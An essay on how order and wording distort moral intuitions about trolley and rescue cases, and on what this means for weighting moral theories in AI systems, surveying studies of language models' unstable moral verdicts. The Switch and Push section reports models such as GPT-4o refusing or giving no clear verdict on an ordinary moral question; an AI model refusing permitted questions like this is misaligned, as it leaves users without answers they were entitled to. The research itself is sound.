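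Misunderstanding may not be the whole explanation. Andow's third experiment also separated the two statements from the final decision, yet it produced the largest order effect of the three. Dabbagh changed several things at once, so the reruns do not show which mattered. Dabbagh also concedes that some people may have agreed only that saving five is a positive aspect of the act, without considering whether it counts as a moral reason. A choice between "agree" and "disagree" would also hide any change in how strongly people agreed. Still, the reruns are the best evidence so far of a kind of moral intuition that resists order effects.

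These intuitions provide little evidence for choosing between the main theories. Consequentialists and believers in double effect agree that the one death counts against acting and the five lives count in favor. They disagree about whether a death counts for more when it is the means of the rescue, and Ross's approach leaves that weighing to judgment. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore close to 1, however stable the intuitions are.

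### Unusual cases

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that philosophers' cases tend to produce unreliable judgments because the cases are unusual and they separate features that normally go together. In ordinary life, for example, shoving a stranger into danger nearly always does more harm than good, so people have no practice judging a shove that saves five lives. Machery concludes that we should suspend judgment about such cases.

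Horvath explains why the argument is limited to unusual cases. Timothy Williamson had objected that if experiments discredit judgments about philosophers' cases, they threaten everyday judgments too, which would lead to a crippling scepticism. The argument might also defeat itself, because its principles about reliable belief may rest on intuitions about cases. Machery and Jonathan Weinberg can reply that they distrust only judgments about far-fetched cases.

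Critics then have to say which cases are far-fetched, which is hard to do without being arbitrary. Horvath suggests that they might instead identify the suspect judgments by their role in philosophy, which is typically to support a claim about what is possible or necessary. But a judgment's role has no obvious connection with how often such judgments are wrong. For example, a verdict on Nick's lie about his Mazda does not become less reliable when a philosopher cites it.

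The experiments also fit badly with Machery's line between strange and ordinary cases. Selling a defective car is an ordinary situation, yet order made a 22-point difference to the share of people who thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger. Switch and Push are equally strange, but order affects judgments about one far more than the other. Rehren found that answers to general questionnaires about morality were about as unstable over time as answers to sacrificial dilemmas. So the strangeness of a case doesn't predict well whether intuitions about it will shift, though it may well make them less reliable.

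Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, suggests a different guide to which intuitions are vulnerable to framing. When a problem has no clear answer, people try to assimilate it to simpler cases they already know how to judge, and the wording affects which cases come to mind. Framing should therefore matter less where the morally important features are obvious, however unusual the story. This would explain why Russ Shafer-Landau's conviction that it is wrong to torture a child seems so secure. The account explains Push less well. Almost half of Lanteri and colleagues' students found pushing acceptable, so the answer was hardly obvious to them as a group, but order made little difference.

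Suspending judgment about every strange case would also make our credences depend much more on our starting assumptions. Simple consequentialism and double effect agree about most everyday choices, so these cases are informative because they are unusual. A verdict that is wrong 40% of the time deserves little weight, but ignoring it altogether makes sense only if it is no more reliable than a coin toss.

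### Double effect and its rivals

Adding a third theory helps show which theories lose support because of the order effect on Switch. This theory absolutely prohibits killing the innocent, so it condemns acting in both Switch and Push. Simple consequentialism approves of acting in both, and double effect, as most people read it, approves of acting only in Switch.

Suppose someone starts with equal credence in all three. Turning the trolley seems permissible to them, and pushing the man seems wrong. The table shows their new credences for various invented error rates, assuming that the errors in the two verdicts are independent.

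| Error rate for Switch | Error rate for Push | Simple consequentialism | Double effect | Absolute ban on killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Double effect does worse in every row after the first because it is the only one of the three that draws support from both verdicts. Its main evidence is that people see a difference between the two cases, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's respondents were much less likely to see one when Switch came second.

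The second row is closest to what the order experiments suggest, since order moves Switch much more than Push. Consequentialism gains nothing from it. Double effect is still four times as probable as consequentialism, as in the first row, because the two theories agree about Switch. The credence that double effect loses goes to the absolute ban, the only one of the three theories that conflicts with the common approval of turning the trolley. Judith Jarvis Thomson's later view that the bystander may not turn it benefits in the same way. The verdicts of people who read Push first and condemn both cases support the ban less than they seem to, because the second verdict partly repeats the first.

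Thomson's verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop is one of the main objections to the doctrine of double effect. O'Hara and colleagues found that order moved judgments of Loop even more than judgments of Switch, so this objection should carry much less weight. The same instability makes it hard to choose between double effect and Thomson's early proposal that one may redirect an existing threat. Both permit turning the trolley in Switch and prohibit pushing the man, so an order effect on Switch weakens them equally. They disagree about Loop, where judgments are among the least stable.

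People who think pushing is wrong can answer one objection by pointing out that their central verdict survives changes of order, but other changes do affect judgments about Push. People are less critical when a trapdoor replaces the shove, and Landy and colleagues found that people become more favorable to a direct killing that saves many when they compare it side by side with another killing. If influences like these raise the error rate for Push, the third and fourth rows apply, and consequentialism gains support.

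### Are intuitions about doing and allowing harm only framing effects?

Tamara Horowitz more directly attacked the doctrine of doing and allowing, the principle that harming someone is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Warren Quinn had defended it with two of Philippa Foot's cases. In both, five people will soon drown. In the first, rescuers can save either the five or one person drowning elsewhere. In the second, the rescuers can reach the five only by running over a man trapped on the road. Quinn judged that the rescuers may leave the one person to drown but may not run over the trapped man.

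In *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998), Horowitz argues that prospect theory can explain such intuitions. Kahneman and Tversky's general theory of choice includes the reference points they used to explain the disease problem, and it holds that losses from a reference point weigh more heavily than equal gains. The trapped man will live if the rescuers leave him alone, so people take his being alive as the reference point and see his death as a loss. The drowning man will die unless somebody helps, so people take his death as the reference point and see leaving him as merely forgoing a gain. Killing the trapped man therefore seems worse than failing to save the drowning man, and people can react this way without relying on any moral principle.

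If Horowitz is right, her argument is more damaging than an order effect. An order effect shows that a verdict is sometimes wrong, but her explanation would lead us to expect the intuition whether or not the doctrine is true. The intuition would then be no evidence for the doctrine, however stable it was.

Prospect theory may explain why the case for going ahead feels weaker on the blocked road, but it has more trouble explaining why going ahead seems forbidden. For money, a loss is commonly estimated to weigh about twice as much as an equal gain. If the same were true of lives, saving the five would count as +5 and killing the one as −2, so people should still favor running him over. Quinn's verdict requires one life lost to outweigh five saved, which takes far stronger loss aversion, even if each further life saved counts for slightly less than the one before. Still, even a partial explanation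 weakens the intuition as evidence for the doctrine, because it makes the intuition more probable if the doctrine is false.

### Replies from Kamm and van Roojen

In *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, Kamm (1998) examines whether this kind of psychology is relevant to moral theory at all. Colombo distinguishes two claims in Kamm's response to Horowitz.

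The distinction between doing and allowing is different from the distinction between losing and not gaining. Losses and gains describe how people end up, whereas doing and allowing describe an agent's role in that outcome. In the disease problem, the disease causes the deaths under either program and either wording, so whoever chooses a program only allows deaths. The wording still changes which program people choose.

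This is a strong reply. To show that the distinction between doing and allowing is just the distinction between losses and gains, a psychologist would have to find that people judge two cases alike when they differ in doing and allowing but involve the same gains and losses. Suppose a man will certainly drown within minutes, and a passer-by holds his head under water. On Horowitz's account, people should already take his death as the reference point, so killing him should seem little worse than leaving him to drown. If people condemn the killing much more severely, as seems likely, gains and losses cannot be the whole explanation.

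Kamm's second claim is that the distinction between doing and allowing, properly understood, resists framing. She thinks people who considered the disease problem carefully would see that both programs only allow deaths, and would stop reversing their choice. Colombo objects that Kamm relies on a prior definition of doing harm as an intrusion on someone's body or possessions. Defenders of the doctrine usually infer it from intuitions about cases, so they can't use a prior definition to decide which of those intuitions to trust. Colombo proposes that people reverse their choice because the wording affects whether they see it as doing harm or allowing it. This fits the original results about as well as Kahneman and Tversky's explanation does, but "400 people will die" does not mean that the program kills them.

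Other experiments count more directly against Kamm's second claim. Haidt and Baron found that the share of people who judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission changed by 30 points depending on order. Bartels (2008) asked people about policies that would knowingly harm a resource to limit a greater harm, or would allow the greater harm to happen. When people evaluated the decisions separately, their approval of doing harm depended partly on how far they endorsed moral rules. When they evaluated both together, the total harm affected their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing did not. The distinction therefore seems sensitive to presentation, even if Horowitz has not shown that it reduces to gains and losses.

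Van Roojen (1999) gives a different reply in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, arguing that Horowitz misunderstands how people use their first reactions. Moral thinking also involves reflecting on those reactions, and this reflection can support a distinction regardless of what first drew attention to it. People who learn that both versions of the disease problem describe the same programs can see that the wording gives them no reason to choose differently. But people who learn that they react more strongly to killing than to letting die may well think, after reflection, that killing *is* worse.

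Reflection is only a partial safeguard, since someone may reflect on a biased reaction and find reasons to keep it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants showed order effects just as large when they were told to reflect. Van Roojen's reply still shows that explaining the first reaction psychologically is not enough to refute the doctrine. Horowitz would also have to explain why people continue to endorse it when they know where the reaction came from.

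### Does consequentialism gain?

If framing distorts the intuitions against consequentialism, it doesn't follow that consequentialism is true. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene rightly ask whether the fault in such conflicts lies with the theory or with the intuitions. But even if it lies entirely with the intuitions, discounting them only returns credence to whatever the other evidence supports, so a consequentialist still needs that evidence.

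Much of the support for utilitarianism also consists of intuitions. Caviola and Greene say that utilitarianism has a natural appeal as an abstract ideal and can sound like common sense. That appeal is an intuition about a general principle, and framing can affect such intuitions. For example, Horne, Powell and Hummel's story about a surgeon lowered people's agreement with saving the most lives. Order can also affect agreement with a premise about as basic to consequentialism as any. In Andow's third order experiment, the share of people who agreed that saving five lives was a reason to turn the trolley fell from 93% to 75% when they considered Push first.

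Even the disease problem, which Horowitz uses against Quinn, is awkward for consequentialists. Its two programs differ only in their possible outcomes and how likely those outcomes are. If wording can reverse people's preferences between the programs, it can distort judgments about which outcome is better, and consequentialism depends on those judgments more than any other theory does.

A consequentialist benefits only by showing that verdicts against the theory are wrong more often than verdicts for it. The order experiments do not show this, because judgments about Push barely change with order. The best evidence comes from experiments, such as those by Landy and colleagues and by Bartels, in which people gave more weight to total harm and the number of lives saved when they saw two choices together. A consequentialist can reasonably say that comparing two acts makes it easier to notice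 how many people each one saves. But a comparison can also draw attention away from whatever is harder to count, and noticing that two acts are similar does not always lead people to choose the one that saves more. In the study by Barak-Corren and colleagues, people who judged Switch and Drop side by side tended to favor acting in both or in neither.

### Trusting principles, trusting steady cases, or adjusting both

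Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, describe two extreme views of how much moral intuitions should matter. Peter Singer has suggested that intuitions are largely misinformation and bias, while Kamm treats agreement with them as almost a requirement for an acceptable theory.

The experiments give no general reason to trust principles over verdicts on cases. Agreement with the principle of saving the most lives shifts after one counterexample. Order affected philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect in one study, but not in a later one. Careful thinkers also revise principles they consider self-evident. Dabbagh notes that Ross first called it self-evident that pleasure is good in itself, then, after more reflection, called it self-evident that it is not. In Dabbagh's own reruns, the principles that best resisted framing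 were only that deaths and rescues matter, which almost every theory accepts.

Another option is to keep only the steady verdicts, but this favors some theories over others. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest study of six dilemmas, verdicts were steadiest on killing a patient for organs, pushing a man off a footbridge and smothering a baby, and least steady on diverting gas towards a worker. Selecting for steadiness would therefore keep many of the cases that people cite against consequentialism and drop some of those in which they are more willing to sacrifice one person for several. That would be fair if steady verdicts were more often true, but they may be steady because people feel strongly about killing someone at close quarters, which would not make the verdicts correct.

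The third option is to adjust principles and verdicts to each other until they reach reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. John Rawls wanted to start only from confident judgments, but *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues against excluding weaker ones in advance. Many weak judgments might together outweigh a single firm one, and nobody can tell whether they do without weighing them. This approach fits Bayes' rule better than the other two options because it lets an unreliable verdict count a little. However, many weak judgments add up to strong evidence only if they do not share an error.

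The method itself can preserve order effects. Someone who starts with Switch may see a difference between it and Push, and adopt double effect to explain it. Someone who starts with Push may judge the two cases alike and reject double effect. Both can then make the rest of their views consistent with that first step, and checking for consistency will not reveal that their views depend on the order of the cases. They would be more likely to notice if they reconsidered the cases in a different order before settling on a principle. They could then treat any verdict that changed as weak evidence for a theory based on it.

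## What this means for weighting moral theories in AI systems

Framing can affect the weights an AI system gives to moral theories in two ways. If developers base the weights on a survey, the order and wording of the questions affect the results. If the system judges cases itself, the wording of a request can change its verdict, whatever weights the developers intended. Both problems can arise together if the survey's participants are language models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) note in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that some researchers propose using language models as participants in psychology experiments.

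### A weight taken from a survey

Suppose an AI system weights the claim that Push and Switch are morally equal by the share of people who rate both cases the same. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, that share was 24% among people who read Switch first and 45% among people who read Push first.

Now suppose the system plans rescues and must choose between two plans, each of which kills one person. The first saves five people and kills one as a side effect. The second saves seven but kills one as a means of saving them. If the difference between means and side effects doesn't matter morally, the second plan is better by two lives. If it does matter, suppose killing as a means is bad enough to cancel out three lives saved, so the second plan is worse by one. If the system gives weight *w* to the view that the difference doesn't matter, it should choose the second plan when 2*w* > 1 −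 *w*, or *w* > 1/3.

| Who answered the survey | Weight *w* | Case for the second plan (2*w*) | Case against it (1 − *w*) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read Switch first | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.76 | First plan |
| Everyone read Push first | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.55 | Second plan |
| Half read each first | 0.345 | 0.69 | 0.655 | Second plan |
| 60% read Switch first | 0.324 | 0.648 | 0.676 | First plan |

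The stakes in this example are invented, but any decision with a threshold between 0.24 and 0.45 would also depend on which case respondents read first. In this example, the choice changes once more than about 56% of respondents read Switch first.

Giving each order to half the respondents makes the weight reproducible, and it prevents developers from picking the order that produces the answer they want. It doesn't make 0.345 the correct weight, since one order may distort judgments more than the other.

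Averaging over orders also doesn't settle which cases to use. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman replaced the shove with a trapdoor, 46% of respondents rated that case and Switch equally if they read Switch first, and 70% did if they read Switch second. The average is 58%, compared with 34.5% for Push. Changing how the victim falls off the bridge moves the weight by about 24 points, slightly more than changing the order of Push and Switch does. The trapdoor case is arguably the better source for the weight, because the rescue plans differ in whether the death is a means, not in whether anyone touches the victim.

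Reading this weight as support for a particular theory is also risky. People can rate the cases equally because they approve of acting in both, as a consequentialist would, or because they condemn acting in both. Most of the change after Push came from harsher ratings of Switch, so many of the additional equal ratings probably came from people who had become less willing to sacrifice anyone. A system that counted them as consequentialists would assign them the opposite of their view. Even a carefully measured share of respondents is only evidence about which theory is true, and under Bayes' rule, 45% agreement does not by itself imply a credence of 0.45.

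A bigger survey does not solve the problem if everyone sees the cases in the same order. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 language models with public votes on 27 cases from a collection called *Absurd Trolley Problems*. More than 15 million people voted on the first case, a version of Switch, and 73% chose to pull the lever. The cases come in numbered levels, and the number of votes falls to about 7 million by the last, which suggests that most people go through them in sequence. If so, hardly anyone judged Switch after another case, and we can't use the votes to measure how much order matters or average them over different orders.

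### The same question asked in opposite ways

Language models are in one respect easier to test than people, because an experimenter can give a model each version of a case in a separate conversation, with no record of its earlier answer. The experimenter can then directly count how often the model's answer changes between versions, and compare that with how often it changes when the same version is repeated.

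Most of these experiments vary the wording of a question or the order of its answer options. They do not test whether judging Push makes a model harsher about Switch later in the same conversation.

Cheung and colleagues compared people's moral decisions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The models favored doing nothing more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. The preprint describes the second study as preregistered with 490 participants. In that study, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should stay on it. According to PsyPost, people did not show this bias toward "no".

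*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison used only 13 pairs of stories and a few models. Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs. In one pair, a friend can end a badly injured deer's suffering by killing it. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and "yes" to both as action bias.

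| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The two Qwen 3.5 models, which are not in the table, had omission bias rates of 27% and 17%. Within each family, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias rate but a high action bias rate, so it was less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B.

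If each pair has one right outcome, every inconsistent pair contains at least one false verdict, so the error rate is at least half the share of inconsistent pairs. At least 28% of Gemma 3 12B's verdicts were therefore false, compared with at least 8% of Llama 3.1 70B's. These rates would be lower on typical moral questions, because Lee and colleagues selected pairs on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different moral theories. Across the eight models, omission bias averaged about 30% on the selected pairs and 12% on a sample of the rest.

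### What a yes-or-no answer mixes together

A model might keep answering "no" because of the word itself, because of its position among the options, or because the model tends to reject whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes by varying the question's phrasing and the options' order and labels. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families gave about 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas. Huang measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias.

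Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning feature off, had the largest overall bias, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from favoring the word "no" and −0.21 from favoring the option printed last. It had almost no tendency to affirm or reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang labeled the options A and B and balanced the labels and their order, it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming the proposal. It was too ready to say it approved of an act when asked whether it approved, and to say it opposed the same act when asked whether it opposed it.

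A model with a serious bias would have passed a test that only swaps "approve" and "oppose". Newer models were not reliably better. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70 and Luna's tendency to affirm from 0.42 to 0.22, but it did not remove every bias in every model.

Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. Two classifying models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and 97.5% of answers clearly favored one course of action. The results correlated strongly with numerical ratings of the same acts (median correlation 0.87). For a developer who wants to know how a model weighs moral considerations, free text and ratings seem safer than a single yes-or-no question. However, the dilemmas were familiar ones that probably appeared in the models' training data.

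In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, even though the labels have no meaning. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up, because the way the options were presented biased the results.

### Rewriting the story

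Most people who ask a model for advice do not give it two neat options. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault in each original post and in rewritten versions of it.

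Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. When each model judged the original post three times, its verdicts differed in 8.3% of disputes on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the effect of small edits as little more than random noise. This is less convincing for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, because its verdicts differed across the three runs in only 3.9% of disputes, but small edits changed 7.3% of them.

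The effect of point of view is much larger than the noise, but it may not come from narration alone. The rewritten stories also dropped the forum's characteristic language, and the instructions to the models were adapted to each format. Changes to the instructions alone had large effects. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. These figures come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each type of verdict, including the least stable types, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% and 24.3%.

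When the models received only the story, with no instruction to judge it, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. Many answers offered support or practical advice instead. The developer's choice of format may therefore affect whether a user gets a verdict at all, as well as which verdict they get.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical and legal cases to emphasize particular values. They also paraphrased the cases without changing the emphasis, a comparison that most studies of people lack. In three small open models, the new emphasis changed between 36% and 47% of decisions on average, while paraphrasing changed between 18% and 22%. Roughly half of the changes might therefore have occurred with any rewording. Some of the rewritten versions also seem to change more than the framing. In one example, a post "with harmful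 ideology" becomes a contested idea that raises an open debate, but a post's harmfulness is surely relevant to whether a moderator should remove it.

Unrelated text can also affect a model's moral judgments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories, such as one about a picnic or a bad smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 percentage points less likely to follow a moral rule in cases with a clear answer. Pleasant and neutral stories also made it less likely to follow the rule, so the stories' emotional tone cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1's answers changed much less, and the stories had no significant effect in the two tests that asked it to judge other people's behavior. Shaw and colleagues were inspired by experiments on smells and noise, research in which many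 effects on people have failed to replicate. A model could still be affected where people are not, because the story is part of the text it processes to produce an answer.

### Switch and Push

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning models are more utilitarian than its other models, as an earlier study had suggested. The prompt in that study named the trolley problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich repeated this prompt, then tried a version that described the case in full and another that asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Each model answered each version 100 times. The table gives the percentage of answers in favor of sacrificing one person to save five.

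| Model | Switch, named only | Switch, described | Push, named only | Push, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear verdict in 69% of its answers to the first question. Someone who tested it only with that question might wrongly conclude that it strongly opposed turning the trolley. With the full description, it always favored turning the trolley, as did two of the other models. If a developer inferred GPT-4o's weight on consequentialism from its "yes" answers, the weight would depend mostly on how often the question triggered a refusal.

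The results for Push were almost the reverse. Describing the case made no difference to GPT-4o but raised o3-mini's support for pushing from 2% to 71%, largely because o3-mini stopped refusing to answer. GPT-4o mini's support rose from 0% to 92% when the question was whether pushing was permissible. This last change need not be a framing effect, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But GPT-4o mini also said "yes" to Switch when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may not reflect any view about the case.

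GPT-4o's answers also varied by date. On March 5, 2026, 30% favored turning the trolley, compared with 14% on March 14, although the question and the listed model version were the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. A weight measured once may therefore soon be out of date.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Averaging a model's answers over both orders to correct for order effects can make unstable values look stable. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. If a model ranks these principles, its choices should be transitive. For example, if it judges physical harm worse than unfairness and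 unfairness worse than disloyalty, it should judge physical harm worse than disloyalty.

Each model answered six sets of questions that differed in how severe the violations were, with the two options presented in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the options changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

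Averaging over orders and severity gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment also put these two principles at the top and bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets of choices that went into it. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that these models had settled, humanlike values.

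Wasson and colleagues inferred each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, with reasoning turned off, so the models might be more consistent if they could reason before answering. The mixture of severities may also explain part of the mismatch, since a model could reasonably rank principles differently for mild and severe violations. But that doesn't justify a change in ranking when the same two options swap places.

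### Whether models shift more than people

The best evidence that models can be more sensitive to framing than people are comes from Cheung and colleagues, who gave both the same kinds of dilemma. Their evidence covers only omission bias and yes-no bias in the models they tested, so it does not show that models are more sensitive to framing in general.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that context shifted the moral judgments of models and people by similar amounts, but the type of context with the largest effect differed. They took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added one of three things: an explicit benefit of breaking it, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person at risk. Most shifts in the 22 models, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, made breaking the rule 5 to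 15 percentage points more likely. Explicit benefits had the largest average effect on the models. Among 132 people, relationships had the largest effect (12 points), followed by suffering (11) and benefits (8).

The human survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the differences between 8, 11 and 12 points may not be reliable. The more useful result is that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding as they do to changes. In a comparison of each provider's best-matching model, GPT-4o mini agreed with people most on the original dilemmas (65%), but its shifts correlated only modestly with theirs (0.28 to 0.50). A developer who checks a model against human verdicts under one frame therefore can't assume it will match them under another.

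Other comparisons between models and people are harder to interpret. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the rewritten stories to a group of people, so nobody knows whether point of view would change 24% of human verdicts too. Most model studies also count changes in one model's repeated answers, whereas human studies usually compare different people, so opposite changes can cancel out in the human results. A fair test would give people and models the same versions and measure how often each changes its verdict, with a retest baseline for both.

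### What developers say about moral uncertainty

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior it wants Claude models to have. It asks Claude to accept that moral knowledge is still developing and to aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" instead of adopting a fixed framework, in a passage quoted in rickmossart's *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*. Anthropic's summary of the document emphasizes good judgment in real decisions, including when people disagree or are unsure about ethics.

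Credences are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims someone believes with a credence of 0.7 are true. If framing regularly produces higher credences under one wording than another for the same claims, the credences cannot be calibrated under both wordings, because the same share of the claims is true either way. Anyone who wants a model to use moral intuitions as evidence and stay calibrated therefore needs to know how much presentation affects those intuitions.

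OpenAI has put more emphasis on who gives the instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how it intends its models to behave. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It argued that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026.

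A model that follows instructions avoids making some moral judgments itself, but wording can still affect its answers. Users ask it for moral advice, and it responds under instructions written by developers. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, merely moving such instructions to another part of the prompt changed more than a fifth of verdicts.

### Recording a range of weights

For each moral claim, a system could store the weights obtained under several frames instead of a single number. For the claim that Push and Switch are equal, it would record 0.24 and 0.45 as well as their average, 0.345. In the rescue example, the threshold of 1/3 lies between 0.24 and 0.45, so the system could detect that its choice depends on the order of the survey. It could then ask a person to decide, or look for a third plan that does reasonably well under both weights. If the threshold were 0.6, the system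 would choose the first plan under either weight, so the order effect would not change its choice.

Huang similarly recommends that researchers testing models report how much the results vary across question formats alongside any value they measure. This would have revealed the instability that Wasson and colleagues' averages concealed. It also takes fairly little work with models, since Himmelreich needed only 100 answers for each version of a question.

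One objection is that the range depends on which frames someone includes. Adding the trapdoor case widens the range from 0.24–0.45 to 0.24–0.70, and no additional frame can narrow it. With enough frames, nearly every decision would count as uncertain. To limit this, developers could choose the frames before seeing the results and leave out those they have good reason to think misleading.

The range of weights shows which decisions depend on the chosen frames, but even a narrow range may exclude the correct weight, because every version of a survey may share the same error.

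### When a verdict should change

A system that gave the same verdict whatever the context would be a bad moral judge. Sauter and Schirmer give the example of someone who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for their own child. Many people think parents have special duties to their children, so this difference could be reasonable. Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could increase or decrease a model's sensitivity to context by altering its internal activity. They suggest that a legal AI system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more.

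Some of the changes in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study may be reasonable too. If a narrator adds that most people they talked to thought they had overreacted, that is some evidence that they did. A harder case involves a man who questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question about whether he was to blame. His confidence may be evidence about his attitude, but it doesn't change what he did.

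Moral theories differ on which changes to a case should change a judgment about it. Simple consequentialism gives a stranger's life the same value as one's own child's, so it implies that a shift in favor of one's child is a mistake unless the outcomes differ in some other way. A theory with special duties to family implies that not shifting is a mistake. Developers therefore can't classify every shift as either a framing effect or proper sensitivity until they have given the theories some weight. They can still require a system to ignore differences that are irrelevant under every serious theory, such as whether an option is labeled A or B.

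When moral theories disagree about whether a difference between two cases matters, a system's weights give a rough standard for how much its verdict should change. Suppose a system gives a weight of 0.7 to simple consequentialism and 0.3 to a theory of special duties, and only the second theory makes smuggling more acceptable, by 40 percentage points, when the patient is one's own child. If the system averages the theories' verdicts, its own verdict should move by 0.3 × 40, or 12 points. If it moves by 40 points, the system is responding to the relationship far more strongly than its stated weights justify.
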